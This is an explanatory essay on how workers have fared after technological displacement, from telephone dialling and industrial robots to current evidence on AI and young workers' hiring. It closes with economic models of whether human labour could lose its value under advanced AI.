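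The evidence on where young women worked instead is stronger. Among those employed, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties often moved into office jobs that paid about as well as operator jobs. Teenagers were more likely to take restaurant jobs, and the typical pay of the occupations they entered was about 2% lower.

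Feigenbaum and Gross looked for the source of the new demand. Cheaper calls can't have been the cause, because telephone companies usually raised their prices when they introduced dialling. Young women did not take a larger share of secretarial or restaurant jobs from other groups. Wages in those jobs did not clearly fall, although the data can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might have hired a stenographer to take notes on patients, which was an old task but new to medical practices. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that these employers had wanted such workers all along but couldn't compete with the telephone company for them.

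Young women's employment did fall after dialling arrived in cities where the Great Depression was most severe. Recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities, where most of the main employers hired men. So young women who were willing to work could still fail to find jobs if local employers did not need them.

### What modern studies find

Recent studies use much better records than the census, but many measure how workers fared on average when technology changed their occupation or firm. Those averages include people who kept their jobs, so the average losses are usually much smaller than those after mass layoffs.

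Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013. People may leave an occupation early if they see it shrinking, so the study used old employment forecasts to find declines that workers probably had not expected. It then compared workers in those occupations with similar workers in other occupations. Over the 28 years, occupational decline reduced average total earnings by no more than 2% to 5%, or about seven to seventeen months' pay. Affected workers earned less while employed, spent fewer years in work, and spent more time unemployed or retraining. Losses were considerably larger for people who had started near the bottom of their occupation's pay range.

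An occupation can shrink over decades as people retire and employers hire fewer replacements, which gives many workers time to adjust. Swedish workers also had some of the smallest losses in the European comparison of mass layoffs, so workers in Spain or Italy might lose more from the same decline.

In *What happens to workers at firms that automate*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) studied individual Dutch firms, using records of what each spent on automation between 2000 and 2016. Firms tend to spend on automation in occasional large purchases, so the researchers could compare workers' earnings before and after one. Over the five years after a purchase, workers already at the firm lost, on average, a total of 9% of one year's earnings, or €3,600 for someone earning €40,000 a year.

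The loss came from working fewer days. In an earlier draft, *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen and colleagues found that wage rates changed little and that state benefits replaced only part of the lost income. Automation also pushed out far fewer people than a mass layoff does, and did so more gradually. Older workers and those with a mid-level education lost more. Spending on computers had no such effect, which suggests that the kind of technology matters.

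Industrial robots appear to have done wider damage. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American commuting zones by how many robots their industries were adopting, much as the China-shock studies compare exposure to imports. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In a country with 100 million workers and 160 million people of working age, 100,000 more robots would therefore mean about 320,000 fewer people in work. But as Feigenbaum and Gross point out, studies disagree about how automation affects total employment, so these figures may not apply to other countries or machines.

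Technology can hurt experienced workers even when it increases demand for their occupation. Leonid Kogan and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), compared the wording of patents with descriptions of what people do at work, and linked the results to American earnings records. Inventions that replaced people's tasks lowered the earnings of workers of all kinds. Inventions that made an occupation more productive raised its total employment and pay, but older and highly paid workers in it tended to lose earnings, probably because their pay reflected expertise in the old methods. A draughtsman with thirty years at the drawing board may have little advantage over a new graduate once the office switches to design software, even if the office hires more people.

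#### A decade of slower earnings growth

A study by the investment bank Goldman Sachs follows more than 20,000 Americans over four decades, including people who lost their jobs, though it is less detailed than the academic research. KTVZ reports that the bank's economists identified occupations that technology had overtaken since 1980. According to Fortune (2026), people displaced from these occupations had real earnings growth nearly 10 percentage points lower over the following ten years than people who had never lost a job. If pay for those who never lost a job grew from $50,000 to $60,000, pay for displaced workers who also started at $50,000 would have reached about $55,000.

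Their earnings also grew about 5 points less than those of people who lost their jobs for other reasons. So about half of the gap seems to come from losing a job at all, and the rest from something more specific to technology. That could be the loss of demand for a worker's skills, but pay might have grown more slowly for people in routine jobs even if they had kept those jobs.

Younger, educated workers in cities adjusted better, according to the CHRO Association's summary of the study. People who retrained had wage growth 2 percentage points higher and were 10 percentage points less likely to lose work again. These figures probably overstate how much retraining helps, since people with better prospects may be more likely to retrain.

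### New tasks

Automation reduces the demand for labour in the tasks that machines take over. Acemoglu and Johnson describe two ways in which demand can recover. The first is growth in tasks that machines still can't do, in the same industry or a connected one. For example, cheap thread raised the demand for weavers until machines could weave as well. The second is the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines.

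New tasks do more than higher output to raise labour's share of income. Suppose a workshop employs ten people, and a machine replaces four of them. If the workshop then doubles its output using more machines, it might employ twelve people but still pay a smaller share of its revenue in wages than it did originally. If it also starts offering custom designs and hires six designers, labour's share can rise again. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation can itself encourage employers to create new tasks, because displaced workers are available to do them. The growth in secretarial jobs after dialling arrived is some of the better evidence for this.

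David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured new work across the American economy in *New Frontiers* (2024) by counting the job titles added to official lists over eight decades. About 60% of workers now do kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Goldman Sachs economists cite the same figure in eWeek's *Goldman Sachs* and argue that new jobs created by technology account for over 85% of employment growth since then.

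Many of the new titles behind the 60% figure are specialised versions of old ones, so the figure doesn't mean that most Americans would be out of work without them. It also doesn't show whether displaced workers got the new jobs. The balance between technologies that reduce demand for labour and those that increase it may also be getting worse for workers. Autor and his coauthors found that automation has reduced demand more strongly since about 1980, while the technologies that increase it have not become more powerful. Since then, new work has appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, rather than in middle-paid factory and office jobs.

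### New generations

New work helps displaced workers only if they can do it. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024), by Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar, explains why an economy can take decades to adjust when workers' skills don't carry over to new work. The paper uses an overlapping-generations model, in which young people enter the workforce as older people retire.

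1. A new technology raises pay in one kind of work relative to another.
2. Existing workers compare the higher pay with how well they could do the new work. If their skills carry over, many switch and the economy adjusts quickly.
3. If their skills don't carry over, most stay where they are, and the pay gap remains wide.
4. Young people see the gap and train for the better-paid work.
5. The economy adjusts as they replace the workers who retire, and the pay gap narrows.

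A simplified example shows how slowly a workforce can shift to a new trade. Suppose 1,000 people work in an old trade, each for 40 years, so that 25 retire and 25 young people start work every year. A machine cuts the old trade's jobs to 600, while a new trade needs 400 workers. If skills carry over, 400 people can switch at once. If they don't, and every young person trains for the new trade, filling its 400 jobs takes 16 years. If only half of them do, it takes 32.

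Eventually, both trades have the number of workers they need, even though none of the original workers changed trade. Until then, the old trade has too many workers, who have to accept lower pay or go without work. Handloom weaving looked much like this for a generation, except that it still attracted newcomers in the early years.

Adão and his coauthors find a similar pattern in rich countries since the spread of computers. Employment in jobs that rely heavily on thinking skills grew strongly among younger generations but barely responded among older ones. A study of only the first few years would therefore underestimate how far the economy would eventually adjust, though it might still be right about people who were in mid-career when the technology arrived.

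### Why labour as a whole recovered

Young people did better mainly because they could still choose what to train for. That choice helped because there was still work that machines could not do. Hand spinners could take up weaving, but the weavers displaced after them had few such options until factories and railways expanded. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators found work in offices and restaurants, except where the local economy had little demand for them.

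In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, which fitted what had happened in spinning. By 1821, after weavers' pay had collapsed, he had changed his mind. He wrote in a letter that year that if machines could do all the work people did, there would be no demand for labour. Every recovery since then has taken place in an economy where machines could do only some of that work.

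## Is AI displacing workers, and how fast compared with past adjustment?

AI has not yet caused job losses large enough to show up in national employment figures. The clearest change is that employers are hiring fewer young people into occupations where AI can do much of the work, and economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused. Nobody knows yet how well people who lose work to AI recover.

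### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers with over 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's records to compare employment across occupations with different exposure to AI, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks language models could take over or speed up. Exposure is high for software developers and customer service representatives and low for home health aides. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms.

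The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the records to June 2026 and uses a simpler measure. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and starts from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups has therefore fallen by 19% relative to the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the relative decline was 15%.

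Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%, compared with about 6% across the whole sample. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

The sample includes only firms that stayed in ADP's records throughout, and it overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. The gap is smaller in national surveys. But it isn't limited to ADP's clients, since a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes similar findings on the hiring of young people elsewhere in the United States and in Britain.

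### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

Suppose a company employs 100 junior programmers, and 20 of them quit or are promoted each year. If it hires only 10 replacements, it will have 90 a year later without laying anyone off.

Most of the American decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations seems to have come from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and that this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so the gap between them came from hiring. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues similarly report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, while fewer contracts are ending.

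Claims for unemployment benefits track layoffs more directly. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker* reports no surge in AI-related layoffs in the state's claims through May 2026. It also reports more claims from college-educated workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, so layoffs may be rising within that group. But these data can't show what is happening to new graduates, because people who have never had a job generally can't claim benefits.

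The ten programmers whom the company didn't hire aren't displaced workers in the usual sense, because they never had the job. An event study couldn't measure their loss, since they have no earlier pay to compare with. If AI harms workers mainly by keeping them from being hired in the first place, the methods economists use to study mass layoffs will miss much of the harm.

### What else could explain the gap

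ChatGPT was released in the same year that American interest rates rose sharply. Higher rates make it more expensive to expand, and technology firms had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap, so they might have hired less even without AI. Graduates also hold most of the jobs in many occupations exposed to AI, and many of these occupations allow remote work, so a weak graduate job market or a retreat from remote work might look like an effect of AI.

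Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones that were similar in these respects. The table covers firms with records going back to 2018. It shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell below growth in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap (percentage points) |
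|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this test, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for education, however, halves it. With all three adjustments, plausible values range from a disadvantage of about 19 points for the exposed occupations to an advantage of 3 points.

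It isn't clear that the comparison should adjust for education. Language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. If AI is replacing graduates' work in particular, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect along with whatever else has hurt graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar divergence among jobs that don't require a degree, which a general slump in demand for graduates would not explain.

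The timing suggests that AI is not the whole cause. Employment trends in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, attributes the declines before 2024 mostly to other causes. That seems right, because few firms could have reorganised their hiring around chatbots within a year of getting them.

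Usage data from Anthropic, an AI company, gives some evidence on the other side. The data tracks whether people hand tasks over to its Claude models or work with the models on them. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but has held steady or grown where they mostly work with the model. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

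### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

An exposed occupation is only one that AI could affect. Denmark has records of which firms actually use AI, but two studies based on these records reach different conclusions.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (first circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*), surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had seen no change in earnings or hours compared with similar workers who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't.

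Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far employment later departed from it. Relative to firms that didn't use AI, adopters' employment was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. Adopters had hired fewer people rather than laying more off. The shortfall was about 25% in occupations exposed to AI and 7% in others.

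The later data in the second study can't fully explain the disagreement, since a gap of 6% had opened by about the time the first study ended. The choice of firms probably matters more. Bonin and colleagues found the shortfall only at firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, while larger adopters kept growing as before. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison group was workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, but about 40% of workers there had used them anyway, which makes any effect harder to detect.

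Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. A small firm that already planned to grow more slowly might buy AI for that reason. Many firms were also rebounding from the pandemic during the two years the study used to set each firm's path, so adopters could have fallen behind just because their rebound had been stronger.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms using chatbots did not drive the fall in young people's employment, and Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the extra job losses in exposed industries to adoption. Most of those losses happened because those industries had more shrinking firms of every kind, including firms that didn't use AI. This suggests that comparisons between occupations exaggerate AI's effect, though adoption figures can also understate it. For example, a translation agency that has never used AI may stop hiring because its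 customers now use a chatbot.

Junior workers' share of a workforce can shrink without a fall in the number of junior jobs. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used employment records from 41 countries to study foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI. Junior workers' share fell at these branches, mainly because senior employment grew.

#### Pay

Most of these studies find little change in wages. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, is an exception. It reports that real wage growth in exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment, which is nearly the reverse of what the ADP records show. The ADP records cover only base pay, so they could miss cuts to professionals' bonuses, but this probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Edlich and Slok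 find the decline among low-paid and service workers and none among top earners. Until somebody explains the conflict, the evidence on pay is weaker than the evidence on hiring.

### Can newcomers still carry a recovery?

Newcomers accounted for much of the recovery from earlier shocks, as in the areas hit by Chinese imports. AI seems to be making it harder for young people to start their careers, so recovery this time depends a lot on whether those who can't get jobs exposed to AI find other work.

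So far, most young workers who would have taken jobs in AI-exposed occupations seem to be finding other work. The two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample in 2022. An 11% fall in those groups would by itself have cut the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations, such as home health aides, made up for most of this, so the total fell by only 1.9%, though employment rose in every older age group.

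*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class of American graduates was looking for work. It finds no significant increase among recent graduates relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. A wider measure, which also counts people who want a job but aren't looking for one, was nearly two percentage points higher for recent graduates but hadn't risen significantly either. Overall employment has also held up in Denmark. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the country's central bank, took this to mean that people whom AI-using firms would have hired had found jobs elsewhere.

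This resembles what happened when telephone companies stopped hiring operators and young women went into offices and restaurants. But an unemployment rate counts graduates as employed whether they write software or serve coffee, and nobody has shown what the alternative jobs will pay over a career. Those jobs also seem to be getting scarcer for some people. The Canaries Dashboard shows that in the year to autumn 2026, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.6% even in the occupations least exposed to AI, while men's rose by 1.1%.

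Slower entry could also leave occupations short of experienced workers later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found employment growing among experienced workers whose jobs rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Beginners normally acquire it by doing the simpler tasks that AI is now good at. If firms stop paying beginners to do those tasks and don't find another way to train them, fewer people will have that knowledge in ten years.

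### Nobody has measured recovery yet

No study has yet followed people displaced by AI long enough to measure whether they recover. Someone who lost a job to AI at the start of 2024 has had less than three years to find another and regain her old pay. Studies of mass layoffs needed at least five or six years of data to distinguish a temporary drop in pay from a lasting one, and the longest used twenty.

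The early signs are mixed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that people laid off from AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find another job, and that workers aged 35 and over are the hardest hit. This is consistent with the ADP records, in which older workers' employment is holding up, because few older workers may be losing their jobs even if those who do have a hard time, as after other layoffs. But "long-lasting" is inferred from the past forty years of technological change, since AI layoffs are too recent to show it.

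It is also hard to tell who lost a job to AI. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or make cuts before knowing whether AI can do the work. *AI rebounding* (Hong, 2026) reports that employers are asking back nearly 20% of the American workers they replaced with AI. Those workers' job loss may be short, though an offer to return doesn't guarantee that they will recover.

### How fast AI is moving

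METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures them by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, on tasks that are largely software. By this measure, the best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours.

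Labour markets have never adjusted nearly that fast. The regions hit by Chinese imports took more than a decade to replace their lost jobs. When skills don't carry over, adjustment may take until one generation has retired and another has trained for different work.

On the evidence so far, AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did but isn't removing jobs any faster. Employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI fell 11% in three and a half years, or about 3% a year. When a city's telephone exchange switched to dialling, it lost at least half of its young operators almost at once.

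Somebody still has to check the work of a model that succeeds half the time. Most jobs also combine several tasks, some of them hard to specify or test, so a firm can automate a few and still need the employee. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new tasks, such as reviewing AI output.

AI adoption is spreading quickly. The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, although about half of those firms said it wasn't yet profitable. Nearly half of American workers use AI, according to surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but many of them use it only occasionally. Even at Danish workplaces that encouraged and supplied chatbots and trained staff to use them, only 28% of workers in exposed occupations used one every day, although 93% had tried one.

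Slow adoption gives people time to adjust, but the transition may still be abrupt. Models keep improving while firms work out how to use them, so a firm that reorganises in 2028 may be able to automate far more of its work at once than it could have in 2026.

#### Retraining for a job that may not last

The time people need to retrain matters because AI could displace workers in the new occupation before they finish retraining. Suppose a 40-year-old loses her job to AI and makes the following choice. All figures are adjusted for inflation.

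1. Without retraining, she can earn $30,000 a year in work that AI doesn't affect.
2. Retraining takes five years. The course is free, but she can work only part-time and earns $20,000 a year.
3. The new occupation pays $45,000 a year until AI takes it over, and then she goes back to earning $30,000.

Retraining costs her $10,000 a year for five years, or $50,000. Each year in the new occupation then gains her $15,000. If AI takes over that occupation T years after she starts the course, and T is at least five, her overall gain is:

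gain = $15,000 × (T − 5) − $50,000

| AI takes over the new occupation after | Years she works in it | Overall gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | −$50,000 |
| 7 years | 2 | −$20,000 |
| 10 years | 5 | +$25,000 |
| 20 years | 15 | +$175,000 |

She breaks even only if the occupation lasts at least eight years and four months from the day she enrols. At the pace METR reports, few people would feel confident predicting what AI will be able to do by then. If she thinks the occupation is equally likely to last five years or ten, she loses $12,500 on average by retraining, so she may sensibly refuse a course that would have paid off.

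A one-year course with the same yearly costs would pay for itself if the occupation lasted 20 months from enrolment, so shorter training would make her much less vulnerable to a wrong guess. Real occupations also tend to shrink gradually, which would give her some warning. But the example assumes that she can always get the $30,000 job. If AI could do that job too, her choice of course would matter much less.

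## Could human labour as a whole lose its economic value for good?

Human labour could lose most of its value for good if machines could do all paid work and were cheap to copy. If some essential tasks still needed people, wages might fall for years and then recover. No economy has come close to full automation, so the evidence comes mainly from economic models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

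Wages can rise while labour's share of output falls, so the two need separate forecasts. In the main calibration of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in AI capital lowers the labour share from 53% to about 52.5%, and AI can raise real wages at the same time. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average wages and lower the labour share, though workers in some industries could lose.

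### Wages when machines can do some tasks

Economists often model production as a set of tasks. A restaurant needs cooking, serving and bookkeeping, and excellent bookkeeping can't make up for a missing cook. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can.

1. All work consists of small tasks, which differ in how complex they are for a machine.
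2. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as computing improves. People can do all the tasks.
3. On a task that both can do, one machine does as much as one worker.
4. Output requires every task, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing less of another.
5. Firms compete, so they pay a worker or a machine what one more of them would add to output.

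Korinek and Suh's simulations use a value of 0.5 for how easily one task can make up for another. With that value, and with overall productivity set to 1, their equations become quite simple:

Y = 1 / (F²/K + (1 − F)²/L)

w = (Y × (1 − F) / L)²

Y is output, w is the wage, F is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Suppose there are four machines for every worker, so K is 4 and L is 1.

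| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Those remaining tasks limit how much the economy can produce, so employers pay well for them. Wages peak when machines can do about 55% of tasks, then fall because too many workers are competing for the tasks that are left.

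The equations apply only up to 80% automation. At that point, with 100 workers, 400 machines and 100 tasks, there are five machines for each automated task and five workers for each human one. Workers are no longer scarcer than machines, so they earn the same as machines. Wages have collapsed even though a fifth of tasks still need people. The labour share falls throughout, even while wages are rising.

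Adding machines can reverse the collapse in wages. With 40 machines per worker instead of four, the wage at 80% automation would be 12.8 instead of 1, because far more machinery would depend on each worker's tasks. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. But once machines can do everything, the wage is 1 however many machines there are, because extra machines can then be used without workers.

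### Does human work have a limit?

Suppose first that there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, so machines never become able to do all of them. Wages then depend on how quickly automation takes over the remaining tasks. The table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run formulas to the values they use in their simulations.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year | Labour share |
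|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Stays above zero |
| 5% | 10% | Stays above zero |
| 12% | 12% | Falls towards zero |
| 15% | 6% | Falls towards zero |
| 20% | None, after a collapse | Falls towards zero |

These growth rates are so high because, when automation is nearly complete, a machine in this model produces output worth half its cost every year. The numbers are less informative than the pattern, in which faster automation raises wage growth up to a point, then lowers it, and eventually makes wages collapse.

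At 12% and 15%, wages grow forever, but labour's share shrinks towards zero because output grows faster, at 18% a year. The March 2024 version of the paper gives a labour share approaching one in this range, but that conflicts with its own growth rates and looks like a mistake.

If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it. In Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario, this takes 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. In a faster, five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that pay ends up about 64% below where it began. Someone earning $50,000 would then earn about $18,000, in an economy growing by 18% a year.

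A fourth scenario is closer to past recoveries. AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks it can't do. Wages collapse, but investment continues, and around the ninth year there is enough capital to make workers scarce again and wages resume growing. Allen explains the eventual rise in British wages in much the same way.

Korinek and Suh think there may be a limit to the work people can do, because the human brain has finite computing power. The usual objection is that people keep inventing new kinds of work, as they did after earlier automation. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. For example, writing instructions for an AI system was a new job, but it consisted of deciding what you want, describing it, reading the result and trying again. A machine that could already do all of these could do the new job as soon as it was invented.

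Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, notes that the only chart in Kulveit and colleagues' paper draws on the 20-year scenario, in which task complexity has a limit. She was initially attracted to the idea of unlimited complexity, perhaps with AI making people more capable, but became less hopeful because high wages for the remaining human tasks would give firms a strong reason to automate them. Korinek and Suh's model omits this incentive because its pace of automation is fixed regardless of wages.

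Scarce resources make the outlook for workers worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals, which receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in their slow scenario, because the shortage prevents the economy from building enough capital to keep up with automation. By year 25, workers are no longer scarcer than machines. Automating research has the opposite effect, since faster innovation can raise the returns to all factors, including labour. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model, so they can't say which would be stronger.

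Labour could also keep its value on average while most people's work loses it. In another version of the model, people differ in the most complex task they can do. A shrinking group at the top earns ever more, and everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

### Wages when computing can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens once AI can do every kind of useful work if it has enough computing power. He assumes that computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing. A firm that could automate a job might therefore still hire a person, because the computing power would be more useful elsewhere.

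Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Possible examples are producing energy, growing food and doing science. People may also value supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps academic economics, but growth doesn't depend on it.

1. The number of people is roughly fixed, so a growing economy eventually has to use compute for all bottleneck work.
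2. After that, a person doing such work adds only what some amount of compute could have added. Employers value her for the compute she saves.
3. Competition sets her wage at the price of that compute.
4. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it can't pay more than this. If it did, firms would automate it.

For the case in which all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill, this gives:

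wage = A × c

labour share = c × H / (Q + c × H)

A is what a unit of compute earns, c is the compute needed to replace one worker at the most demanding task she can do, H is the number of workers, and Q is total compute.

Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing each takes one unit of compute, and a unit earns $50,000 a year.

| Units of compute | Total output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
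| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

In this model, labour's share of income collapses even though nobody's pay falls, because compute grows and the number of workers doesn't. Doubling all the inputs doubles output, so extra compute doesn't lower what each unit of compute earns.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. On those figures, compute would have to grow 80,000-fold to 8-million-fold to match 8 billion brains. If it doubled every year, that would take about 16 to 23 years. He also cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 for compute, at which labour's share of income would be indistinguishable from zero.

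#### Would wages really hold up?

Restrepo also proves that, in his model, workers' total pay can't fall below what it was before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets in the model already make output as large as possible, so their pay must be at least what it was before.

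Restrepo's result seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's model, which predicts that wages will collapse, mostly because the two use different starting points. Restrepo's proof begins with an economy that uses no compute. In the four-machine example above, workers earn 1 both before any automation and after full automation, which satisfies his result, but by the end they have lost more than 60% of their peak earnings. Today's workers already benefit from machines that require their labour, so a guarantee that starts from an economy without such machines protects them much less than it seems to.

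The guarantee also covers only total pay, so a surgeon could lose most of her income while a cleaner's rose. And it assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. People in the zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for the land and energy they need. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help supply more energy and usable land. He adds that wages and income from land combined would still rise, though that only helps people who own some land.

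The speed of the change depends on what limits automation. Wages adjust gradually if compute is scarce, but if compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can automate a whole category of work at once. People doing the last tasks that AI can't do may earn very high wages until a new algorithm can do those tasks too.

Workers would lose leverage even in the good version of this future. Restrepo points out that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas the AGI economy would carry on without them. A strike would therefore have little force, even if the strikers were well paid.

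#### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

The case that labour's share of income will fall is much stronger than the case that it will fall to zero. Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that unless machines and people become perfectly interchangeable, labour's share reaches zero only if capital grows without limit. For that to happen, investors must keep earning enough to justify adding more capital, however much already exists.

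The rapid progress that makes AI good at replacing people could also limit how much AI capital investors build, because it makes existing hardware lose value faster. Suppose savers want a 4% return after depreciation. Equipment that loses 10% of its value each year then has to earn 14%, while AI hardware has to earn 34% if rapid progress makes it lose 30%. Returns usually fall as capital becomes more plentiful, and investors stop adding to the stock of capital once returns fall to that threshold. Labour's share of income might then settle at 30% or 40%.

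*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) produces a similar range. In its model, labour's share of income settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people and at about 60% if new tasks fully offset it. These results depend mostly on the strength of the forces each model includes, so they can't show which outcome is likely, though they do show that zero is an extreme case. If labour's share settled at 40%, employers would still depend on people, and the argument for gradual disempowerment would be considerably weaker.

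### Goods that people value because people make them

Some work may resist automation because customers want a person to do it. People go to concerts partly to see other people perform, so a robot that played just as well would not offer the same thing. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides a product is part of its value. He compares this change to the move of 40% of American workers from farms to factories and offices.

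Philip Trammell gives this idea a precise form in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people consume K units of machine-made goods and L units of human-made ones, and their satisfaction is:

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, so people don't have a strong preference for human work. But each additional good of either kind adds less satisfaction than the one before. The number of machines can grow, while the supply of human labour stays roughly fixed (L = 1).

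Prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers. For machine-made goods that is 10e^(−K), and for human-made goods it is e^(−L), or about 0.37. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives total spending on each, and so the labour share:

labour share = e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + 10K × e^(−K))

| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit of them | Wage, in units of machine-made goods | Labour share |
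|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 810 | 99% |

Once people have ten units of machine-made goods, they barely want an eleventh, so they spend nearly all their money on the work of musicians, athletes, cooks and other human workers. Both wages and labour's share of income rise as machines become more productive.
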